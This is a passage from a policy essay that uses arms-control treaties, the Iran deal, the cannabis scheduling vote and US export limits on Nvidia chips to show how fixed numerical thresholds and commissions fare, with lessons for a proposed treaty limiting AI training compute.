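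This understanding helped a government that tested honestly but did little for the one monitoring it. If the 145-kiloton device yielded 155 kilotons, the monitoring government might estimate 114 or 211. It could not tell a slight breach from a serious one, or whether a breach was deliberate. The text did not define "slight", and no third party had authority to decide what it meant.

The original treaty included a partial remedy for the measurement problem. It required the two countries to exchange geological data and the true yields of some past tests, so that each could calibrate its estimates for the other's sites. But the exchange would happen only when they ratified the treaty, and the United States was reluctant to ratify it while it doubted that it could verify Soviet compliance. In 1976 both governments announced that they would observe the limit anyway, and they continued to test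 without the data that might have settled their arguments.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The fact sheet at the Reagan Library (1984) calls the evidence "ambiguous" and says officials could not reach a definitive conclusion, yet it finds that "a number of tests" were a "likely violation". The White House directive *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (December 1985) repeated the finding. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987), Reagan said that the government was reviewing its methods for estimating Soviet yields, but that the finding would stand in the meantime.

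A "likely violation" was enough to do political damage. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) cited Soviet violations as one reason to consider the treaty flawed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, some members of Congress wanted the United States to respond to one alleged breach with a test of similar size, but the administration declined. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’* reported that the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed a later set of charges, which included the tests, as an "anti-Soviet song and dance".

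A complete ban on testing would have removed the argument about size, since any confirmed explosion would have been a violation. Schelling saw the same advantage in "no gas" over "some gas". But a ban would still have left some doubt. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 18 months from August 1985, and Reagan's 1987 report mentions "numerous ambiguous events" in that period that American officials could neither connect to nuclear testing nor rule out as tests.

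In June 1990 the two governments replaced the treaty's verification rules with a much more intrusive protocol. The Arms Control Association lists its three methods as hydrodynamic measurement, seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. For the first, inspectors run a cable down a hole close to the weapon. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and its speed reveals the yield with few assumptions about the geology hundreds of kilometres away. Each country had tried this method at the other's site in 1988. The protocol allowed hydrodynamic measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspections of those above 35, so checks began well below the treaty's limit.

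The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, sixteen years after the signing. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

Despite the quarrel, the limit restrained both countries. In 1971 the United States had set off a bomb of almost five megatons under an Alaskan island, about 33 times the later limit of 150 kilotons. Seismologists might confuse 150 kilotons with 300, but nobody could have hidden a test as large as the 1971 one. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* credits the limit with reducing the explosive force of new warheads. The limit did not stop the development of new weapons, since both countries went on testing below it. A crude limit could rule out the largest tests as long as the parties tolerated uncertainty about tests close to it.

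A limit on training compute could face the same difficulty if one government had to estimate another's runs from outside. An analyst might estimate a run's FLOP from a data centre's electricity use, but would have to assume what share of the chips' speed went into useful work. If the real share was 40% and the analyst assumed 60%, a legal run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would look like 1.35 × 10^24, over the limit in MIRI's drafts. Access to the laboratory's own records would make the estimate more accurate, as the cable did for nuclear tests.

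### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, used numbers to define what counted as a new missile. The American government first wanted to ban all new types of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), according to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article in the CIA's archive. The Soviet government refused, and the two sides agreed to allow one new type each. They then had to decide how much either side could improve an old missile before it counted as a new one.

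The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, uses a list of features to define a new missile. A missile is new if it differs from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in whether a stage burns liquid or solid fuel. It is also new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differs by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of what the missile delivers, including its warheads and the devices that aim and release them. The drafters allowed for ordinary engineering changes. For example, a missile could become lighter by more than 5% if it carried fewer warheads, and the dimensions of the one permitted new type could keep changing for up to 25 test launches.

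The Soviet Union tested the SS-24 missile in October 1982 and declared it its new type. In February 1983 it tested the SS-25, a smaller, road-mobile missile with one warhead. Timbie (1985) summarised the resulting dispute in *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a memorandum for the State Department's second-ranking official. The Soviet government claimed that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The United States disagreed because the two missiles differed in throw-weight.

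The two sides were far apart. *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, a 1985 press report, gives the American view that the SS-13 could carry only half as much as the SS-25, and the Soviet reply that Washington had underestimated the SS-13. Gertz (1986), who described a secret American report, put the SS-25's advantage at 50%. By either figure the new missile was far outside the 5% margin. For the Soviet claim to be true, the SS-13's real throw-weight had to be well above the American estimate:

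2.0 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.90, or 90% above it

1.5 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.43, or 43% above it

An error that large seems unlikely, but the treaty gave no way to rule it out. It limited the change to 5% without recording the throw-weight of any existing missile, so each side measured the change from its own figure for a weapon designed about twenty years earlier.

American officials also had an argument that did not depend on the SS-13. A modernised single-warhead missile with a device for aiming its warhead had to carry a warhead of at least half its throw-weight. A missile that could lift 1,000 kilograms, for instance, could not carry a single 300-kilogram warhead, because its owner could later add two more. The Reagan administration argued that the SS-25 broke this rule if it was a modernised old type, and broke the limit of one new type if it was new. In January 1984, however, the administration had data on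 the warhead's weight from only one test.

The United States obtained such data largely by intercepting telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends to its makers during a test. Soviet engineers encrypted much of it. SALT II prohibited encryption only when it impeded verification, and deciding whether it did was a matter of judgment. According to *SALT Shakers*, another article in the CIA's files, the clause stayed vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because the United States could not list the signals it needed without disclosing what its intelligence services could intercept.

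The parties could take disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, which also dealt with the ABM Treaty on missile defence. Under SALT II the commission could "consider" ambiguous situations but had no power to rule on them. When American officials asked for explanations of the SS-25, Soviet officials continued to say that they complied fully. They in turn accused the United States of planning two new missiles, the MX and the Midgetman, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*.

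The American government grew more certain that the SS-25 was a violation as evidence from the tests accumulated. In January 1984 it called the missile a "probable violation". In October 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. The White House directive of that December based its finding of a violation on nearly three years of test data. The added evidence did not change the Soviet position.

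On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II, which it had never ratified. His main stated reason was a pattern of Soviet violations, including the SS-25 missile, encryption and a radar station that breached the ABM Treaty. He had long called SALT II seriously flawed, so a clearer definition of a new type of missile might have removed one complaint without changing his decision. That November the American air force deployed its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles, which took the United States over the treaty's limits.

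Other numbers in SALT II fared better. For each existing missile with several warheads, the treaty lists the most warheads tested on it, such as seven for the American Minuteman III and ten for the Soviet RS-20, and forbids testing or deploying more. Reagan's 1987 report lists four Soviet violations of SALT II and three further probable or apparent breaches, and none concerns these caps. This doesn't prove compliance, particularly since encryption hid part of the evidence. But because the treaty itself stated the starting figures, neither side could claim that the other had misjudged the old missile.

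The START treaty of 1991 applied that approach to size and weight. The two countries declared technical data for each missile and exchanged telemetry from their tests, but they still argued about what made a missile new. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* calls throw-weight the best measure of a weapon's potential but says the Soviets resisted counting it at all. In the end, an increase in throw-weight made a missile new only if it reached 21% and the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5%.

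An AI treaty that treats old and new models differently needs this kind of definition. The November draft by Scher and colleagues sets a higher limit for new models, so a laboratory that heavily modified an old model would want to call the result new, the opposite of what the Soviet Union wanted for its missile. After the training, the same laboratory might prefer to call the model old, because the draft exempts existing models from some restrictions.

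Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold for fine-tuning resembles the 5% rule, and it would fail in the same way if the parties disagreed about a model's original training compute, which many developers have never published. The parties could avoid this by registering each existing model when they sign, along with its training compute, test results and a digital fingerprint of its parameters. They could later use the fingerprint to prove that somebody had altered the model, but not to tell whether the alteration mattered, since a small change to the parameters can correct a model's grammar or teach it a dangerous skill.

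## What happened when chip export rules used fixed numbers?

Since 2022 the United States has controlled sales of AI chips to China through published numerical limits and decisions about individual products. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, twice responded to new limits by making a chip that fell below them, much as Japan had designed a carrier under 10,000 tons. The government restricted the first chip by changing the published limits and the second by sending Nvidia a letter about that chip.

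### A chip that met one condition out of two

The controls also began with a letter. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. The requirement took effect immediately. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. Export lawyers call this kind of letter an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use, but rarely did so at the time, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022).

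Six weeks later the department replaced the comparison with numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the department's export control office, required a licence for any chip that met two conditions together. The chip had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of performance:

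score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The limits were therefore just low enough to cover it. Officials would start from a presumption of refusal for most licence applications.

Nvidia made the A800 by keeping the A100's arithmetic speed and slowing its links to 400 gigabytes per second. Euronews (2022) reported the new chip on 8 November, 32 days after the government released the rule, and quoted Nvidia's statement that it "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. That assurance was necessary because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock that a customer could remove would not have been enough. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter, so it had probably started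 work in response to the August letter, which used the same two measures.

The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Its links ran at about half the H100's speed, an industry source told Reuters (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban*, 2023). The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the chip. The H800 scored 15,832 on performance, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence.

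Slower links lengthen a training run because chips wait longer for each other's results. Halving link speed doubles the wait, so a run in which H100s spend 10% of the time waiting for data takes 10% longer, and one in which they spend 30% waiting takes 30% longer. Engineers can hide part of the delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit. DeepSeek did this when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to the company's technical report.

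Companies also had trouble with the calculations the rule required. One complained that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, acknowledged the ambiguity and provided a new counting method.

### Performance per square millimetre

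The government announced the revision on 17 October 2023. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. The new limits dropped the condition on transfer speed, although one of the bureau's replies to public comments in the same document states that it kept it. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 now needed a licence, however slow its links. The score became "total processing performance", and the bureau added a second measure:

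performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density measure was meant to stop customers from buying many small chips in place of one large one. An H100 scores 15,832 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, a density of 19.4. If Nvidia had cut the design into quarters, each piece would have scored 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still have been 19.4. The rule also required a licence for chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, so the quarters would have needed one. Ten pieces scoring 1,583 each would not have, but the customer would have had to connect ten chips to replace one.

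Below these limits the bureau created an intermediate band. It covered chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company could sell these to China after notifying the government and waiting 25 days, unless officials objected. MIRI's book draft likewise treats an agency's lack of response as consent.

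In a filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800, its versions for the Chinese market, among the chips that would need a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, which would have left a month for last orders. The government closed this gap with an individual notice on 23 October, telling Nvidia that the limits already applied to its most powerful data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023).

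Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, or 1.3% below the start of the intermediate band. Its density was 2.9. The company could hardly have done better with a single piece of silicon. To stay out of the band at a score just under 2,400, a chip has to be larger than:

2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres

At a performance score of 2,400 or above, the permitted density falls to 1.6 and the minimum area doubles to 1,500 square millimetres. The machines that print advanced chips can make a single piece no larger than about 860 square millimetres. Nvidia used a chip the size of the H100 and disabled many of its arithmetic units.

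The table applies both sets of limits to six chips, using Nvidia's published specifications. The H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory, went on sale after the 2022 limits had lapsed.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Links (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
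| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | about 450 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia redesigned its chips much faster than the government repaired the rules. The A800, its first redesign, was public 32 days after the 2022 limits, and the government took another 343 days to announce a repair. Nvidia was taking orders for the H20 by early 2024, a few months after the second set of limits, but the government did not restrict that chip until April 2025, almost 18 months after announcing those limits. The A800, which Fortune (2023) described as "a clever tweak", was legal. Nvidia had announced it openly and sold it to customers the government could identify.

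### The H20 from April to August 2025

The 2023 limits measured arithmetic and area, which left Nvidia free to give the H20 fast links and fast memory. This made it well suited to inference. A model writing an answer has to read its parameters from memory for every token, so memory speed often determines how fast it can write. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and stores each in one byte. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 about 3,350, so for one user at a time their top speeds are:

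H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

The legal chip, the H20, was therefore faster at this task than the chip it replaced, though an H100 can serve many users at once more efficiently. For training, where arithmetic matters most, the H20 was less than a sixth as fast as the H100.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. According to Nvidia's filing six days later, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two, and officials cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The government had regulated the features that its numerical limits did not cover, without publishing a new rule. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use, and later recorded a charge of $4.5 billion.

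Three months later, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia wrote in its next quarterly report that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

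The H20's technical features did not change between April and July. Administration officials' strategic argument for allowing sales was that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American chips and buy fewer from Huawei. People had made that argument before April. Officials may have come to find it more persuasive, but taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. The licences mattered little because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few.

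In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. For chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule also required independent testing in the United States and capped Chinese sales of a product at half its American sales. The government arranged to collect its 25% as an import duty when the chips arrived for testing.

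The January rule restored fixed numbers, but used them to set which chips officials could consider for licensing. The new ceiling was more than four times the score at which officials had previously presumed they would refuse a license. The H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20, which the government had blocked as too dangerous nine months earlier. Licensing officials can account for technical changes that a fixed number doesn't capture. In this case, their decisions also followed a trade negotiation, and a company planning its next chip could not predict the result from the chip's specifications.

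### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026 American controls applied mainly to where chips went and who owned them. A Chinese company could rent computing from a data centre in a third country, train a model there and bring home the parameters. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports of Chinese companies using foreign data centres and asked the public how it might regulate this. A general rule on remote access followed three years later.

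The Commerce Department released that rule on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) and Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. TechCrunch put this at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

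The drafters anticipated some ways around the number. A company cannot stay under it by dividing a training run between two connected sites, because linked data centres that share work count as one. MIRI's November draft has no such rule for successive training runs. A supplier also cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

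Even so, the permitted amount is large. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 750 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's ban, in about 16 days. A company that rented 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres would also seem to stay within the limit. This setup would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for inference, because each site could answer separate questions.

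The government again reserved discretion. It can require a licence by telling a supplier that a particular sale carries an unacceptable risk, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This would let it act against the ten data centres without changing the number. It will also judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). For ordinary chip shipments, the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China, and lets the government name more countries later. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. The remote-access control also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

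Trade diplomacy does not always loosen controls. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set numerical limits by country worldwide and which no government had ever enforced. Exporters had spent months preparing for those limits before officials announced in May 2025 that they would ignore them.

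### How much weaker were the legal chips?

The 2022 limits mostly failed to restrict training as long as Nvidia could supply the A800 and H800. Nvidia had to make its products worse to comply, as defenders of the limits can point out, but these chips were only slightly worse. They kept their full arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek showed that good engineering could make up for much of the lost link speed.

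The case is stronger for the 2023 limits. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s, plus the buildings, electricity and connections to run them. Nvidia expected its sales to China and other restricted destinations to "decline significantly" (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The limits made large training runs slower and more expensive, even though a product designed around them was on sale within months. They did much less to restrict inference, which became more important as developers trained models to reason at length.

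The second set of numbers was harder to evade partly because the bureau had seen Nvidia use the A800 to get around the first. The bureau removed the measure Nvidia had exploited and anticipated the next obvious workaround, selling smaller chips. Parties to a treaty could revise its annex in the same way, provided they could change the numbers about as fast as developers found ways around them.

Changing a limit this way would be much harder among rivals. The bureau issued both the 2022 and 2023 limits as interim final rules, which take effect before officials consider public comments. It defended this by noting that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Nvidia could lobby against a change but had no vote, and China had no say. Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, the Chinese and American governments would each have a seat on the council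 and a veto, so either could block a change meant to close a loophole like the A800 that one of its own laboratories had found.

The US government also had little trouble getting the data it needed, because the 2022 rule used the highest performance figure in a chip maker's own manual or brochure. A treaty commission would depend on data that laboratories want to keep secret.

A treaty would at least make some sudden reversals harder. One president could permit H200 exports without asking another country, whereas under MIRI's drafts other governments could block an exemption for an AI project. But when only two governments hold vetoes, as in the November draft, they can agree to exempt each other's projects, even if those projects are unsafe.

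## When does a commission's judgment become political?

A commission's ruling is politicised if its members base it on other interests, such as securing a trade deal or slowing down a rival, rather than on the facts of the case and the purpose of the treaty. Governments that lose a case often claim the ruling was politicised, so this definition is useful only if outsiders can check whether a ruling meets it.

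One way to check whether a ruling was political is to ask whether the commission member would have ruled the same way if another country's laboratory had proposed the project. Another is to look for rulings that change while the facts stay the same, as the American decisions on Nvidia's H20 chip did in 2025.

Honest disagreement produces a different pattern. Suppose the evidence on a planned training run leaves an even chance that the model will be dangerous. An American and a Chinese inspector could easily disagree about it. A cautious inspector might refuse nearly every such run, but would then refuse the ones at home too. If an honest inspector is as likely to approve a doubtful run as to refuse it, the chance of ruling in the home country's favour in eight doubtful cases out of eight is:

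(1/2)^8 = 1/256

With only two cases the chance is one in four, so a commission's first few rulings would prove little. The calculation also treats the cases as alike. An honest inspector would refuse one country's laboratories more often if their plans were riskier, so outsiders would need to see the facts of each case as well as the votes.

The table compares three bodies that have ruled on borderline cases under international agreements. The members of all three were governments with their own stake in the rulings.

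| | Standing Consultative Commission | Joint Commission | Commission on Narcotic Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement** | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 |
| **Members** | The United States and the Soviet Union, later replaced by Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Iran, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU | 53 elected states |
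| **Voting rule** | Both sides must agree | Consensus on most matters | Simple majority under the 1961 convention |
| **Borderline question** | What counts as testing "in an ABM mode"? | Must all of Iran's material and equipment count toward the limits? | Is cannabis one of the most dangerous drugs? |
| **Outcome** | A definition in 1978 and a partial dividing line in 1997 | Exemptions in time for a deadline | 27 to 25 for taking it off the strictest list |
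| **What the public saw** | Little at the time | Nothing until a leak after seven months | The scientific advice and each state's vote |

### A radar that stopped tracking missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed ordinary air defences, provided that neither country gave them the ability to stop such missiles or tested them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define that phrase, and the United States announced its own interpretation in April 1972 without Soviet agreement.

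In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking long-range missiles as they came down on a test range. According to a State Department history printed with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Soviet engineers might have been using the radar to measure the flight of their own missiles, or taking a first step toward turning the SA-5 into a missile defence. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet officials denied testing any air defence radar in an anti-ballistic-missile mode and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars to take measurements. The tracking stopped a short time later.

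The commission never decided whether the tests had broken the treaty. It had only two members, each with a veto, so it could not have found against either. But it let the Soviet government drop a doubtful practice without admitting anything, and the American government used it in the same way. While working on its Minuteman missile silos, the United States covered some with shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Soviet officials said the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The Americans insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but they cut the size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979.

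By then the two governments had turned the radar dispute into a rule. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, signed in November 1978, lists what counts as testing a radar in an ABM mode. One example is tracking a long-range missile while guiding an interceptor toward it. A missile merely crossing the radar's field of view during normal operation does not count. Both countries also promised not to use air defence radars to measure long-range missiles at their test ranges, so this could no longer be an innocent explanation for tracking like the SA-5's. They agreed to resolve any remaining ambiguity "on a mutually acceptable basis", which meant either government could still veto a resolution.

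Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the senators that too much precision could be a mistake. He said numerical limits on testing might encourage the other side to design around them, while general language often made it easier to challenge the other side's actions. He also thought only one of the Soviet complaints, the one about the shelters, was legitimate, though a Soviet commissioner might have judged them differently.

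The commission's procedures stayed the same when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, but its work changed. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the administration downplayed the commission throughout its first term, and public charges of cheating limited it further. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, claims that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use the meetings only to make accusations. In 1985 Weinberger called the process "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

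He had some reason to be impatient. The Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites, which the treaty permitted, and did not admit the breach until 1989. But cooperation never stopped entirely. In June 1985, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'* reported, the two sides signed two minor understandings, one of which dealt with air defence radars at test ranges.

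### Three kilometres per second or five

In the 1990s the commission faced the harder question of how to separate "theatre" missiles from the longer-range strategic missiles covered by the ABM Treaty. The treaty drew no precise line between them, and the United States wanted better defences against theatre missiles after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the parties had once counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By that standard, a defence against China's 3,500-kilometre theatre missile would fall under the treaty.

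American negotiators proposed that the treaty cover only interceptors with a demonstrated ability to destroy targets travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about 5, and modern strategic missiles at least 7. Russia wanted to set the target speed at 3, and also to cover any interceptor that itself flew faster than 3. The army's planned interceptor, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, was below Russia's interceptor speed limit, but two navy designs, at between 4 and 4.8, were above it.

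Both sides had respectable technical arguments, and engineers with no national loyalty could have disagreed over them. The Americans wanted to judge a system by what it had done in tests, while the Russians feared that an interceptor might be able to stop their missiles even if nobody had tested it against one.

Other parts of the negotiation are harder to explain as honest disagreement. In 1994 the United States offered to accept the limit of 3 kilometres per second for land-based interceptors. It also asked for up to six tests a year of faster naval interceptors and a limit of 5.5 kilometres per second for an air force programme. Republicans then took control of Congress and objected to the talks. In 1995 the administration reportedly went back to its original position, although nothing about the missiles had changed. Russia demanded bans on lasers and on interceptors in space, but wanted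 to allow interceptors with nuclear warheads, which it might have built itself.

The two sides settled in 1997. An interceptor slower than 3 kilometres per second would be legal as long as nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors had the same target limits and could not be based in space, but each government would judge for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty. The Standing Consultative Commission (1997) text allowed any party to raise concerns about those systems in the commission. The Clinton administration said this gave Russia no veto, but some Russian observers thought it did.

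Four years of talks therefore produced a fixed limit for the easy cases and left the difficult ones to national governments. According to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*, Russian and Ukrainian officials said the agreements did not resolve every issue. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

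### Exemptions in time for Implementation Day

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set numerical limits on Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. Among other limits, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which a country can enrich further for use in weapons. The main sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps.

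Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, reported that some of Iran's stocks and facilities were over the limits on that day and that the Joint Commission had secretly exempted them in advance. The exemptions covered some low-enriched uranium, some uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and large "hot cells", which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. The report also described a loophole in the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Landay (2016), in *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal*, relayed the critics' charge that the commission had bent the rules, letting Iran "evade some restrictions" so that sanctions relief could start on schedule.

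American officials denied that the commission had loosened Iran's commitments, and said the deal itself made the commission's work confidential. Albright and Stricker's *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* acknowledges that supporters of the deal said the report exaggerated. Some of the exemptions were technically reasonable. If uranium is so thoroughly mixed into waste that nobody can practically recover it, counting it toward the 300-kilogram limit does nothing to prevent a bomb. The Wisconsin Project, in *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy*, said the exemptions themselves appeared minor. It worried more that a body working in private could later grant larger ones without outsiders knowing.

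A critic could still point to the timing. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted, and the other governments wanted their agreement to begin. A veto protects a limit only if at least one member wants to enforce it, and all of them had a reason to approve the exemptions. The exemptions may have been both justified by the facts and convenient, so no one can establish the motive from the outcome alone.

If the commission had published the documents in January 2016 with its reasons, independent engineers could have checked whether the uranium was recoverable. Instead, the Obama administration told Congress about the main decisions in confidence on Implementation Day, according to Mosaic's *Secret Exemptions to the Nuclear Deal Favor Iran and Subvert Congressional Oversight* (2016). When the news leaked in September, people's reactions depended largely on whether they already supported the deal, as Albright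 and Stricker observed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, did not post the documents until December (The Weekly Standard's *UN Agency Publishes Secret Iran Deal Docs On Exemptions Obama Admin Dismissed*).

### Cannabis and the advice of the World Health Organization

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs sorts drugs into schedules, with Schedule IV for especially harmful drugs that have little medical value to offset the harm. Cannabis was in Schedule IV from the start, although no international scientific review had examined it. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched one in December 2016, according to *CND monitor* (2022). Two years later, its expert committee found no evidence that cannabis was particularly liable to cause ill effects like those of other Schedule IV drugs. It also noted that some cannabis preparations showed medical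 promise (Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation Removing Cannabis* (2020)).

The WHO can only recommend a change, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on it. The commission postponed its vote on cannabis more than once. In March 2020 it delayed the vote until December, and its *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2020) cites the complexity of the recommendations and a need to clarify the reasoning behind them. On 2 December it removed cannabis from Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, as DW's *UN drug agency votes to loosen control on cannabis* (2020) reported. If one supporter had voted against the proposal, the vote would have tied 26 to 26 and the proposal would have failed.

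The votes followed political groupings. EU governments had agreed on a common position beforehand, and all those on the commission voted for the change except Hungary, which the European Commission later took to court for departing from that position. Russia, China and most African members voted against the change.

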